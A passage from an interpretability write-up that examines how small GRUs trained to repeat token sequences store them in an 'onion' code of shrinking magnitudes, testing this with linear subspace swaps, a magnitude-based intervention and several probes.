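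Failing the pair test is more informative than failing the single-token test, because any network that passes the single-token test must also pass the pair test. If each position has its own subspace, we can assign the subspaces of tokens 1 and 2 to the first pair, and the subspace of its second token to each later pair. Changing token 3 then means replacing the subspaces for pairs (2, 3) and (3, 4), which are those of tokens 3 and 4, with their values from the source. Token 4 is the same in base and source, so only token 3 changes. A network that fails the pair test therefore has separate subspaces for neither single tokens nor pairs, provided that the search would have found them.

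### Why swapping fails on an onion code

If the small networks use an onion code, both tests had to fail because, as Csordás and colleagues write, "any direction will cross-cut multiple layers of the onion".

In an ideal onion code, the state is $h_L = \sum_j s_j\, v(i_j)$, with a single positive scale $s_j$ for each position. The formula for the edited state can be rewritten as

$$\hat{h} = h^{\text{base}} + P\,(h^{\text{source}} - h^{\text{base}})$$

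where $P = R^\top \operatorname{diag}(m)\, R$ is a projection, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen dimensions and drops the rest. Suppose that $P$ should swap position $k$ and no other.

If a base and a source differ only at position $k$, with symbol $x$ in the base and $y$ in the source, their states differ by $s_k d$, where $d = v(y) - v(x)$. The swap must transfer all of this difference, so $P(s_k d) = s_k d$.

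If a base and a source differ only at another position $l$, again with $x$ in the base and $y$ in the source, their states differ by $s_l d$. The swap must transfer none of this difference, so $P(s_l d) = 0$.

Because $P$ is linear, the scales cancel, leaving $Pd = d$ and $Pd = 0$. Both can hold only if $d = 0$, in which case $x$ and $y$ have the same vector and the network could not distinguish them. The two positions differ only in scale, and a linear map cannot separate them by scale.

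The decoder only picks the symbol with the highest score, so the edited state needn't be exactly right, but this doesn't help separate the positions. If all token vectors have the same length, the swap turns $x$ into $y$ when more than half of $d$ gets through the projection, that is, when $d \cdot Pd > \tfrac{1}{2}\, d \cdot d$. This condition doesn't depend on the position, so a swap strong enough to change $x$ to $y$ at position $k$ makes the same change at position $l$, unless the smaller tokens underneath change which symbol scores highest.

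The argument also applies to pairs. In that case, the source matches the base next to position $k$ but can differ further away, and any position further away can serve as $l$. Every sequence of four or more tokens has such a position.

The worked example from the previous section shows what goes wrong. The vectors were $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$, $c = (-1, 0)$ and $d = (0, -1)$, with scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. Let the base be *b a a d*, the source *b c b d*, and the wanted output *b c a d*, so that only the second token should come from the source:

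| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| Base, *b a a d* | (0.56, 0.936) |
| Source, *b c b d* | (−0.4, 1.096) |
| Wanted, *b c a d* | (−0.24, 0.936) |

The tokens *a* and *c* differ only in the horizontal coordinate, so that is the natural one to swap. The result is (−0.4, 0.936), which the decoder peels as follows:

| State | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 0.936) | *b* | 1 × *b* |
| (−0.4, −0.064) | *c* | 0.4 × *c* |
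| (0, −0.064) | *d* | 0.16 × *d* |
| (0, 0.096) | *b* | 0.064 × *b* |

The output is *b c d b*. The second token is right, but the swap also deleted the *a* at position 3, because that token's 0.16 was part of the same coordinate and the source has no *a* there. The decoder then reaches *d* one position early. It subtracts *d* at the scale for position 3, which is too much, and the excess looks like a *b*.

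Swapping the vertical coordinate gives *b a a b*, and swapping both gives the source. No slanted direction in the plane works either, because the edited state always lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the base state to the source state, and all the states that decode to *b c a d* lie inside that circle. Adding the right multiple of $c - a$ to the base state would produce *b c a d*, and the researchers tested an edit of that kind next.

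### Channels that decay at different rates

The proof assumes that each position has one scale for the whole state. If a GRU's gates close at different rates in different channels, the scales do not cancel, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

In the two-channel example given earlier, the token contributes (1, 1) at position 1 and (0.4, 0.2) at position 2, about 18° apart. A linear map can now separate these two contributions. For example, the map $(h_1, h_2) \mapsto (h_1 - h_2) \times (2, 1)$ leaves (0.4, 0.2) unchanged and sends (1, 1) to zero. It can also magnify errors in the state about threefold, and this magnification grows as the two directions get closer together.

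A map like this is a slanted projection, which distributed alignment search with a rotation cannot produce. After a rotation the subspaces stand at right angles, so the search could separate the two positions exactly only if their contributions were perpendicular. They never are when both positions use the same channels. If channel $i$ has scales $s_{k,i}$ and $s_{l,i}$ at the two positions, the dot product of the two versions of $d$ is

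$$\sum_i s_{k,i}\, s_{l,i}\, d_i^2$$

Gates between 0 and 1 make the scales positive, so no term in this sum can be negative. The sum is zero only if every channel that matters is closed to one of the two positions, in which case the code is a set of separate subspaces rather than an onion.

So if a network's decay is uneven, we would still expect the tests to fail, but their failure no longer shows that linear subspaces are absent. Slanted subspaces could exist that the search could not reach. They would have little room, since nine of them have to fit side by side in 48 or 64 dimensions. The decay of the 64-channel network also looks fairly even in its gate plot, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

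The premise clearly fails in the word-repeating LSTM of Momeni and colleagues, because the direction of a speech sound turns with its position. They ran a version of the same search on it, learning the rotation and assignment and using subspaces that covered one position or two neighbouring ones. This search did worse than an edit that assumes a shrinking scale and a turning direction. So a linear swap does not necessarily work well even when tokens change direction with position.

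### Was the search at fault?

A learned search can fail because there is nothing to find or because it gets stuck. Getting stuck is a concern here, since the subspaces would be small and the assignment is a noisy discrete choice. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for a network of the same size in which the search would succeed.

They trained GRUs with 64 channels on the same task but without output feedback, giving the network only a padding token at each step of the repeat phase. These networks also solve the task, with an exact-match accuracy of 1.00. They cannot peel in the usual way, because the token to subtract never comes back as input. On them the search did much better:

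| Test at $N = 64$ | With output feedback | Without output feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Pairs | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The pair result resolves most of the worry. The search can find linear subspaces in a 64-channel state, and the gap between 0.01 and 0.95 is far too large to attribute to luck in training. The single-token result is less reassuring because the runs differed a lot, with a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

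A success could also be an artefact if the search were flexible enough to force the right outputs from any network. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running distributed alignment search on untrained networks with random weights. The search beat chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. That check involved a different task, but a 64-channel GRU is outside the range of widths where the search beat chance.

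Csordás and colleagues conclude from the control that the 64-channel networks without feedback store pairs. That would be odd, because pairs help a network look up a token when it returns, and no token returns here. The single-token test is also harder than the pair test. It changes about half of the tokens and requires all of them to be correct, so a method that handled each token correctly 85% of the time would score about 0.37. The pair test risks an error on only one token. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.95 may therefore come from the difference between the tests rather than from how the networks store tokens, and imperfect single-token subspaces could explain much of both scores.

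The control has two further limits. It does not cover $N = 48$, because networks of that size without feedback do not learn the task well enough to serve as a comparison. It also shows only that the search finds orthogonal subspaces when a network has them, and does not test whether the search finds non-orthogonal ones.

### Slanted subspaces in number tasks

That last gap matters because there is evidence that GRUs sometimes use slanted subspaces. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied distributed alignment search to GRUs that had to read between 1 and 20 tokens, then a trigger, and produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end marker. A natural program for this task keeps a count that goes up in the first phase and down in the second. The researchers looked for a subspace that holds the count,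 swapped its contents between sequences, and scored whether the network then produced the right number of tokens.

In one version of the task, the tokens to be counted differ from the response token. In the other, the same token serves in both phases. The GRUs, which had 128 channels, solved both, but the search gave very different results:

| Alignment of the count | Different tokens in the two phases | Same token in both phases |
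|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0.946 | 0.370 |
| Any invertible linear map | 0.991 | 0.991 |

When both phases used the same token, anyone who searched only at right angles would have concluded that the network has no linear count. Allowing slanted directions raised the score from 0.370 to 0.991. The same-token version is also the one that resembles the repeat task, where every symbol is an input in both phases and the network must store it in the first and remove it in the second.

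So the failure of the rotation-based search in the small repeat networks does not by itself rule out linear subspaces. Inferring an onion code from that failure also requires the proof, which covers non-orthogonal maps too because it uses only the linearity of $P$. But the proof assumes a code with one scale per position, which is what is in question. Csordás and colleagues did not try the more flexible search on their GRUs, and doing so would be an easy and useful check.

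A high score from the more flexible search would need careful interpretation, however. Grant and colleagues found that the search also matched the same networks to a different program, which keeps two separate counts and compares them, with scores of 0.974 and 0.981 for the two counts in the same-token version. The single count is the difference between the other two, so a slanted map can convert between the programs. They therefore do not claim that the same-token GRUs contain a distinct count, only that a linear map can recover one from the state and control it. The flexible search did not fit every program this well, as a third reached only 72% and 89% in the two versions.

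In the version with different tokens, wider GRUs tended to give better scores with a rotation, which also matches the results from the repeat task. Grant and colleagues speculate that subspaces are more likely to be at right angles when there are more dimensions.

The search could be extended to any invertible map, including curved ones, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this would make the test uninformative. Under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, such maps reached 100% on a language task in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. A search of this kind would presumably also find "position subspaces" in the 48-channel GRUs, but the finding would be meaningless.

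The form of a non-linear explanation therefore has to be specified before the test. The onion hypothesis uses a single vector per symbol and a scale that depends only on position, and it predicts exactly what to add to $h_L$ to change a given token.

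## Editing a stored token by magnitude

No linear swap could turn *b a a d* into *b c a d* in the worked example, but anyone who knows that the scale of position 2 is 0.4 can make the change by subtracting 0.4 of *a* from the state and adding 0.4 of *c*. Csordás and colleagues used this arithmetic in a test of their trained GRUs called the onion intervention. When rotations failed in the number tasks, Grant and colleagues widened the class of linear maps. The onion intervention instead assumes a particular code and has to learn its vectors and scales, with no swapping of subspaces.

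### The learned parts

The first learned part is a table $E$ with one vector of $N$ numbers for each of the 30 symbols. It should record what each symbol contributes to the hidden state, apart from the scale. The GRU already has an embedding table, but its vectors pass through a weight matrix and a $\tanh$ before they affect the hidden state, so they don't show a token's direction in that state. $E$ is therefore learned from scratch.

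The second part is a formula for the scale at position $j$:

$$s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Each of $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ is a vector of $N$ learned numbers, so every channel has its own scale. The first term matters most. Its overall size is set by $g$, and if $\gamma$ is below 1, the term shrinks by the same factor from each position to the next. The term $\beta j$ adds a straight-line rise or fall, and $b$ adds the same amount at every position. The toy model needs only the first term, with $\gamma = 0.4$ and $g = 2.5$ in every channel, which gives 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The other two terms allow for scales that don't shrink by a constant ratio.

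To replace the old token at position $j$ with a new one, the researchers add the scaled difference of the two table entries to the final state:

$$h' = h_L + s_j \odot \left(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\right)$$

The GRU then starts its repeat phase from $h'$, and the output should be the original sequence with that one token changed. The input sequences come from the GRU's training data, and the new token is chosen at random. Training adjusts $E$ and the four scale vectors, while the GRU's weights stay frozen, as in the search for subspaces.

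The onion intervention had $34N$ adjustable parameters, or 1,632 at $N = 48$ and 2,176 at $N = 64$. The search for single-token subspaces had 1,608 and 2,656 at those sizes, so having more parameters can't explain a better score for the onion intervention.

The individual learned values mean little, because different values can produce the same edit. The edit uses only differences between table entries, so adding the same vector to every entry has no effect. Doubling one channel throughout the table and halving its scale at every position also has no effect. The ratio between a channel's scales at two positions is therefore meaningful, but the size of a single scale is not.

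The researcher also has to supply the old token. A linear swap doesn't need it, because it overwrites whatever the chosen dimensions contain. The onion edit adds a difference, which is right only if the token being subtracted is there. If someone mistakes the second token of *b a a d* for a *d* and adds $0.4(c - d)$, the state becomes (0.16, 1.336), which decodes as *b b a d* instead of the intended *b c a d*. A successful edit therefore shows that someone who already knows the old token can replace it, but not that the token can be read from the state.

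### The wrong scale

In the worked example $c - a = (-2, 0)$, so the edit at position 2 adds $0.4 \times (-2, 0) = (-0.8, 0)$ to the state (0.56, 0.936). The result is (−0.24, 0.936), exactly the state that the toy model reaches when it reads *b c a d*. Peeling confirms it:

| State | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.24, 0.936) | *b* | 1 × *b* |
| (−0.24, −0.064) | *c* | 0.4 × *c* |
| (0.16, −0.064) | *a* | 0.16 × *a* |
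| (0, −0.064) | *d* | 0.064 × *d* |

The same difference at another position's scale gives something else:

| Scale used | Edited state | Decoded sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (position 1) | (−1.44, 0.936) | *c b b c* |
| 0.4 (position 2) | (−0.24, 0.936) | *b c a d* |
| 0.16 (position 3) | (0.24, 0.936) | *b a c d* |
| 0.064 (position 4) | (0.432, 0.936) | *b a d b* |

At a scale of 0.16, the edit changes the wrong *a*. Which *a* it replaces depends only on the edit's size, not its direction.

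A slightly wrong scale can also spoil the output. Any scale between about 0.31 and 0.75 makes the second token come out as *c*, but the whole sequence is right only between 0.368 and 0.432. After outputting *c*, the decoder subtracts it at the correct scale for position 2, so any error in the edit's scale stays in the state. That error has to be smaller than the smallest token stored underneath, here the *d* at 0.064. In a nine-token sequence the smallest token has a scale of 0.00066, so the scale of an edit to the first token must be accurate to within a tenth of one percent. A trained GRU may be more forgiving, since its scales may shrink more slowly and it may not subtract fixed amounts. Still, exact match on the whole sequence is a much stricter test of an edit's size than checking only the edited token.

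The formula has one built-in error because it gives each position the same scale in short and long sequences, whereas a GRU's scales depend on length. In the idealised GRU with a ratio of 0.4, an edit that always uses 0.6 at position 1 falls short by 0.4 times the scale of the last token, whatever the length. The shortfall is smaller at later positions. It doubles if the old and new vectors point in opposite directions, but it is still smaller than the last token's scale. A single scale per position is therefore workable, though the error uses up much of the margin.

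### Results on the smallest networks

| | $N = 48$ | $N = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy, no edit | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Onion intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Linear swap of adjacent pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These are means over five runs, and the onion scores have a standard deviation of 0.03. The first row is roughly a ceiling, because even a perfect edit gives the GRU a sequence that it might have failed to repeat anyway. Relative to that ceiling, the intervention succeeds in 87% of cases at $N = 48$ and 90% at $N = 64$. (The introduction to the paper gives a figure of about 90% without this adjustment, which is the average over all six network sizes and a little generous to the two smallest.)

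The pair swap is the fairer linear comparison because, unlike the single-token swap, it also changes one token at a time.

A GRU's candidate depends on the old state, so changing the second input token could alter what the network writes for the third token and every later one. The onion edit leaves out these effects and changes only the second token's own contribution. Since the edit usually works, the effects must be small or must rarely matter for decoding. They may account for some of the failures, as may the dependence on length, the rigid formula or rounding. Csordás and colleagues don't break the scores down by position or sequence length, which would help to separate these causes.

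Replacing a token by subtracting one vector and adding another would also work on other codes, such as one that gives each position its own subspace, but it would then need a separate table of vectors for each position. The onion intervention uses one table for all nine positions. There are 870 ways to replace one of 30 symbols with a different one, so 30 vectors and four scale parameters per channel have to cover 7,830 combinations of replacement and position.

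The sharing is looser than it sounds because each channel has its own decay rate, and uneven decay changes a token's direction from one position to the next. The intervention can fit these changes, so a high score doesn't establish that a token keeps the same direction at every position, as the onion code requires. A high score also doesn't rule out position subspaces, since the same intervention works on the largest networks, where linear swaps succeed. For the small networks, the evidence for a fixed direction comes mainly from the gate plot, in which all 64 gates close in sync. A version of the intervention with one scale shared by all channels would test for a fixed direction directly, using four scale parameters instead of 256. Csordás and colleagues report neither such a version nor the decay rates their intervention learned.

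### The control with a restricted scale

To test whether the shrinking scale matters, the researchers repeated the experiment with part of the formula fixed, and accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.21 (apparently at $N = 64$, the size discussed in the paper's preceding sentence). This control is important because the scale distinguishes the onion edit from any other edit that adds a difference of vectors.

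Unfortunately, it isn't clear what they fixed. The paper gives the control as $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, which turns the formula into

$$s_j = j + (g + b)$$

This scale still rises by 1 at each position, but its magnitude need not grow, because $g$ and $b$ remain free. If $g + b = -10$, the scale runs from −9 at position 1 to −1 at position 9, and the learned table can absorb the minus sign. The token's contribution then shrinks linearly to one ninth of its initial size. A scale that ignores position would need $\beta = 0$. The researchers may have meant this, but the paper's wording is ambiguous.

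Under the $\beta = 0$ reading, the control tests whether the edit must depend on position at all, and under the $\beta = 1$ reading, it tests whether a straight line could replace the exponential curve. A constant can exactly match a steadily shrinking scale at one position, and a straight line can do so at two. On sequences of four to nine tokens, one correct position per sequence would score about 0.17 and two would score about 0.33, so we can't tell from a score of 0.21 which control was run.

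Either way, accuracy collapses without the exponential term, which supports the onion code over a code with a constant scale. If the printed version is correct, the control is stricter, because it also rules out a gentle linear decline. Neither version shows that an exponential is the best description. Learning nine free scales per channel, one for each position, would show how much accuracy the formula loses and whether the scales fall fast enough for peeling.

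### A feature space for the onion code

The usual tools of interpretability describe a hidden state as a list of features that a researcher can change one at a time. With a linear code, a rotation supplies the list. Csordás and colleagues define a non-linear counterpart for the onion code. A probe $\mathcal{P}$ decodes the token sequence from $h_L$, and an encoder $\mathcal{F}$ then lists the table vectors of the decoded tokens, followed by whatever is left of the state once they have been subtracted:

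$$\mathcal{F}(h_L) = \left\langle E[\mathcal{P}(h_L)_1],\ \dots,\ E[\mathcal{P}(h_L)_L],\ h_L - \sum_{j=1}^{L} s_j \odot E[\mathcal{P}(h_L)_j] \right\rangle$$

To get back to the state, multiply each token vector by its scale, add them up and add the remainder. (The published sum starts at $j = 2$, which would leave the first token in the remainder and count it twice on the way back. It is presumably a misprint.)

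For *b a a d* in the toy model, the features are *b*, *a*, *a*, *d* and a remainder of (0, 0). In a GRU, the remainder would hold anything else the network keeps in its state, such as a count of the tokens.

The researchers write that converting a state to features and back would be exact with a perfect probe, and that their probe, at 98% accuracy, causes some loss. With the sum corrected, though, this round trip is exact for any probe, because decoding adds back exactly what the encoder subtracted. Even a probe that guessed at random would recover the original state, since its errors would all end up in the remainder. Probe accuracy matters for the opposite round trip, in which someone picks a set of features, builds a state from them and encodes it again. This should return the same features. Otherwise, changing one feature could alter others, and the list would not consist of separate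 parts.

The next step is to swap features between two inputs, as in a linear interchange intervention. Let the base be *b a a d* and the source *b c b d*, and take only the second feature from the source. The new list is *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* and the old remainder, and the state built from it is (−0.24, 0.936), the same as before. Csordás and colleagues show that this always happens. If the base has token $a_j$ at position $j$ and the source has $b_j$, replacing one feature and converting back gives

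$$\hat{h} = h^{\text{base}} + s_j \odot \left(E[b_j] - E[a_j]\right)$$

All the other terms cancel against those in the remainder. This is exactly the onion intervention. So wherever the probe decodes both tokens correctly, a successful edit is also a successful swap from any source that has the new token at that position.

If the features are separate parts, several swaps should work at once. Exchanging the first two features of *b a a d* adds $(a - b) + 0.4(b - a) = 0.6(a - b)$, which gives (1.16, 0.336), the toy model's state for *a b a d*. This edit keeps the same tokens and changes only their scales. It would be a useful test on a trained GRU because it would manipulate position itself. Lee and colleagues list token position as the feature that the GRU encodes in concentric layers, but the published intervention only replaces the token at a fixed position.

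Sutter and colleagues' objection to very flexible maps is weaker here because the onion map consists only of one vector per symbol, a simple formula for the scale and a decoder. The edit doesn't use the decoder when the researcher already knows the old token. Running the same intervention on untrained GRUs would still be sensible, though a single difference of two vectors seems unlikely to make a network that has never learned to repeat produce the right sequence.

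### Where the token vectors come from

Csordás and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the equivalence argument. In a linear interchange, the new content comes from the hidden state that the GRU computed for the source. In the onion version, the source only determines which token's vector to take from the learned table. The sources *b c b d* and *d c c c* lead to the same edit at position 2 because both have *c* there, and the edit doesn't require running the network on either source. The researchers therefore call the meaning of these token vectors external to the model.

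The onion test is easier to pass than a linear swap in one respect. Training chooses its table entries for their effect on the output, so they might push the GRU into states that it never reaches by itself but that happen to decode correctly. A linear swap only moves what the network stored for one input into its state for another, so a success shows that the network's own representation transfers between inputs.

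The gap between 0.87 and 0.01 therefore overstates how much better the onion code describes the small networks. The onion method had learned content as well as a learned scale, while the linear method learned directions but had to use existing content. A fairer comparison would also give the linear method a learned table, with each position's vectors confined to their own subspace.

The qualitative conclusion is less affected. Borrowed content does not disadvantage a network with separate subspaces, because the content is already in the right form, and linear swaps that use it score 1.00 on the largest networks. The onion table also has little scope to exploit shortcuts, since each of its vectors has to work at all nine positions, against 29 other symbols and in any sequence. The missing link leaves it uncertain whether the GRU itself builds its state from these vectors or whether they are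 merely effective for controlling its decoder.

Two experiments could largely settle this. One is to run the GRU on *b c a d* and measure how close its real hidden state is to the edited state for *b a a d*. The two states should nearly coincide if the table describes what the network writes. The other is a true onion interchange, with content from the network's own states. In the toy model, the state for *b c a d* minus the state for *b a a d* is (−0.8, 0), the difference between *c* and *a* at the scale of position 2. Multiplying it by 0.4 gives (−0.32, 0), and adding that to the state for *b a a d* makes the same replacement at position 3, giving *b a c d*. On a trained GRU, this version would require learning only the scales. The 2024 paper reports neither experiment.

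## Reading the sequence out of the final state

The onion intervention works only for someone who already knows which token to remove. To find out whether the tokens can be read from $h_L$ without that knowledge, Csordás and colleagues froze their 64-channel GRUs and trained five kinds of probe to recover the whole sequence:

| Probe | What it receives | How it reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
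| Linear | $h_L$ | All positions at once | 0.01 |
| Multilayer perceptron | $h_L$ | All positions at once | 0.04 |
| GRU without output feedback | $h_L$ as its starting state | One position at a time | 0.25 |
| Onion probe | $h_L$, then what is left after each subtraction | One position at a time | 0.97 |
| GRU with output feedback | $h_L$ as its starting state, then each token it has just output | One position at a time | 0.98 |

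The scores are means over five runs. They must count whole sequences, because even random guessing would get 3% of single tokens right.

The linear probe turns the 64 channels into 270 scores, one for each of 30 symbols at each of nine positions, and picks the highest-scoring symbol at each position. The perceptron does the same but has one or more non-linear hidden layers in between. The paper doesn't give the perceptron's width or depth.

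The two GRU probes have their own weights and learn only to decode. The one with feedback has the same design as the original network, and the researchers included it to check that decoding is easy to learn. It scores slightly above the original network's 0.97, perhaps because its weights don't also have to read the input.

A probe can score low on whole sequences and still get many of the individual tokens right. If errors were independent across tokens, a score of 0.01 on sequences of six or seven tokens would mean that the probe got about half of the tokens right, and a score of 0.25 would mean about 80%.

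### The onion probe's loop

The onion probe starts from $r_1 = h_L$ and repeats two steps for each position $j$:

$$\hat{y}_j = \operatorname{argmax}\, c(r_j)$$

$$r_{j+1} = r_j - s_j \odot E[\hat{y}_j]$$

The classifier $c$ scores all 30 symbols, and the probe outputs the highest-scoring one. It then looks up that symbol's vector in a learned table $E$, multiplies it by the scale for position $j$, and subtracts the result. The scale follows the same formula as in the onion intervention, with separate values for each channel. This loop works like the toy model's peeling, but with learned scales and a more powerful classifier.

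That classifier is a two-layer network with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) and (0.02, 0.04, 0.06) become the same vector. This suits an onion code because the remainder shrinks with every subtraction, and normalisation restores it to a standard size before the classifier chooses a symbol. Csordás and colleagues say that the probe can work without normalisation but learns much faster with it.

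(In the printed formula, the first layer adds a bias before the normalisation, so a faint remainder could disappear behind the bias. The accompanying text describes normalising the inputs, which would avoid this.)

### Why the decoded token has to come back

The GRU probe with output feedback scores 0.98, while an otherwise identical probe without it scores 0.25. Feedback helps the decoder remove the contributions of tokens it has already output. In the worked example, the vertical coordinate of the state after *b a a d* is 0.936, the sum of 1 from *b* and −0.064 from *d*. To read out *d*, the decoder must first subtract exactly 1, leaving −0.064.

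With feedback this is easy, because the highest score selects the symbol *b*, and the symbol selects a stored vector that contains no trace of *d*. Choosing a symbol in effect rounds 0.936 to 1. Without feedback, the GRU has to do this rounding inside its own update. Shrinking the coordinate would shrink the contributions of *b* and *d* alike, and the smooth curves of $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ are poorly suited to rounding.

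The GRU without feedback still decodes a quarter of the sequences, though it may succeed mainly on short ones. If the test sequences are spread evenly across lengths four to nine, a probe that could decode only four tokens would score 0.17, and one that could decode up to five would score 0.33. The published results don't include a breakdown by length.

However, a network that stored pairs of adjacent tokens would also need feedback, so needing feedback does not prove peeling. The onion probe is more informative because it uses the decoded token only to subtract a vector.

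### What the linear probe's failure shows

Low probe accuracy can mean that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Here the information is present, because the GRU itself repeats 97% of sequences from the same state. The probe failures therefore reflect the format in which $h_L$ holds the tokens.

An ideal onion code defeats a linear probe from the second position onwards. Take any two symbols $x$ and $y$, and measure how far each state lies from the state for *x x* in the direction $v(y) - v(x)$, with a ratio of 0.4:

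| Sequence | Distance from *x x* | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x x* | 0 | *x* | *x* |
| *x y* | 0.4 | *x* | *y* |
| *y x* | 1 | *y* | *x* |
| *y y* | 1.4 | *y* | *y* |

All four states lie on one straight line. The first token changes only once along this line, so a single threshold is enough to read it. The second token alternates between $x$ and $y$, but a linear probe can switch its prediction only once along a line, so it gets the second token wrong for at least one of the four sequences. Appending the same tokens to all four sequences shifts their states by the same amount, so both results still hold.

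If the network uses an onion code, a linear probe should therefore read the first token well and later tokens less accurately. Measuring accuracy at each position would test this directly, but the paper reports only the score for whole sequences.

The same argument supports a more graded test that uses polynomial probes of increasing degree. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) studies families of simple probes whose power doesn't depend on the coordinates used to write the state. It proves that, under its definition of simplicity, the only such families are polynomials up to a fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. A polynomial of degree $k$ can change sign at most $k$ times along a line. In an onion code the second token changes three times and the third changes seven times, so reading them perfectly requires at least degree 3 and degree 7 respectively. A full degree-3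 probe on 64 channels needs about 48,000 coefficients per symbol, which is practical, but a degree-7 probe would need more than a billion.

The search for position subspaces could find only orthogonal ones. The linear result also partly fills that gap, because a linear probe does not require the subspaces to be orthogonal. If each position had its own subspace, even one not orthogonal to the others, and a linear classifier could tell the 30 symbols apart within it, some linear probe could read the whole sequence.

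Training is also less likely to be at fault. Training a linear probe with the usual loss is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution as it can when learning a rotation. It could still stop too early if the right readout needed very large weights to magnify faint signals. The researchers' failure to find a linear readout is therefore fairly strong evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

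The probe may also have targeted the wrong feature, as happened with the Othello model described earlier. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a two-layer perceptron predicted the board state much more accurately than linear probes did. This suggested a non-linear code until other researchers relabelled the pieces and found that linear probes worked well too.

A comparable change for the repeat task would be to number the positions from the end of the sequence. If the GRU had one subspace for the last token, another for the second-last and so on, a linear probe trained with positions numbered from the start would fail, because the subspace for each position would vary with sequence length. The gate plot makes this unlikely, since the gates close gradually as the GRU processes the sequence forwards. Retraining the probe with the positions reversed would be an easy way to check.

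### Is one-pass decoding impossible?

The perceptron's failure is weaker evidence. Csordás and colleagues overstate the probe results when they conclude that an onion code is "impossible to decode" without feeding outputs back into the decoder. Their GRU without feedback decodes a quarter of the sequences, and peeling is a function of $h_L$ that a larger network could compute in one pass.

One can build such a network by unrolling the onion probe's loop into a sequence of nine classifiers and nine subtractions, with each choice of symbol computed inside the network. The network receives $h_L$ once and returns all nine tokens. *From Flat to Hierarchical* similarly unrolls matching pursuit's repeated selection and subtraction into a fixed number of encoder steps.

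A small perceptron would have trouble learning this function, though. Nine-token sequences that use only $x$ and $y$ produce 512 states along the line, and the ninth token changes 511 times from one end to the other. If the perceptron has one hidden layer of units that are each zero up to a threshold and linear above it, each unit can bend the output only once along the line, so the perceptron needs at least 510 units to read the ninth token correctly in all these sequences. A deeper network can subtract the first token, which moves the clusters for different first tokens on top of one another, so that later layers can process them all in the same way.

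A score of 0.04 therefore shows only that one perceptron of unreported size did not learn to read the code in a single pass. A wider or deeper one might do better. A perceptron's training could also get stuck, unlike the linear probe's.

### What the onion probe's success shows

The tokens in the repeat task are random and independent, so no probe can supply a token that the state has lost. This rules out the long-running concern, described by Lee and colleagues, that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what a representation contains. A score of 0.97 therefore means that the state contains the sequence.

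The probe can still perform the computation that makes the sequence readable. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a related concern that a complex probe may infer features the network doesn't use. An onion probe with a two-layer classifier and a separate scale for every channel is flexible enough for this to be a concern.

Csordás and colleagues applied the same probes to the 64-channel GRUs without output feedback that had served as controls in the subspace tests. The onion probe scores 0.96 on these networks even though linear swaps of token pairs work in them, so its success doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The linear probe scores 0.89, and the other three score between 0.95 and 1.00.

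The probe could read separate subspaces. If each position has its own block of channels, the classifier only has to read the first block that isn't empty. The subtraction can then clear that block, since each channel can have its own scale. The scale formula can't activate a block for exactly one position, but it can come close enough for a trained classifier to compensate.

Editing the control networks is harder than reading them because the GRU's own decoder has to produce the intended sequence from the edited state. The onion intervention succeeds in 41% of cases on these networks, compared with 87% on the networks with feedback. The large gap between reading and editing suggests that much of the onion probe's success on the control networks comes from its classifier.

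An editing method designed for an onion code can work quite well on a network that also uses direction to mark position, so a successful edit can leave it uncertain which code the network uses. In the word-repeating LSTM, Momeni and colleagues found that edits with the onion formula worked in 63% of cases when the result was a made-up word and 90% when it was a real one. A formula with a shrinking scale and a turning direction worked in 72% and 93% of cases, with fewer parameters.

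### The combination that identifies a layered code

The contrast between the linear probe and the onion probe is more informative than either score alone:

| Networks with 64 channels | Linear probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with output feedback | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Trained without output feedback | 0.89 | 0.96 |

When the linear probe succeeds, the tokens can be read from fixed directions, and a high onion score adds little. When it fails but the onion probe succeeds on the same states, the tokens are present, but the decoder has to remove earlier ones to reach later ones. The second row also shows that a linear probe can read most sequences from 64 channels when the code allows it, so the network's size alone doesn't explain the 0.01.

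This combination doesn't establish that a token keeps the same direction at every position. To test that, the onion probe would need a linear classifier and a single scale per position, shared by all channels, so that it could neither clear separate blocks nor follow a direction that changes between positions. A strict onion code would score high on this restricted probe, while a linear probe would read the first token and fail on the rest.

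## How hidden-state size and output feedback change the encoding

The contrast between failed linear methods and successful onion methods comes from GRUs with 48 and 64 channels. It fades as the hidden state grows, because the linear methods begin to work while the onion methods keep working. Csordás and colleagues ran the same tests on four larger sizes, all of which repeat the test sequences almost without error:

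| With output feedback | $N = 128$ | $N = 256$ | $N = 512$ | $N = 1024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap of single tokens | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap of adjacent pairs | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GRU probe without feedback | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

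At 512 and 1,024 channels, the single-token swap works, so each position has its own subspace.

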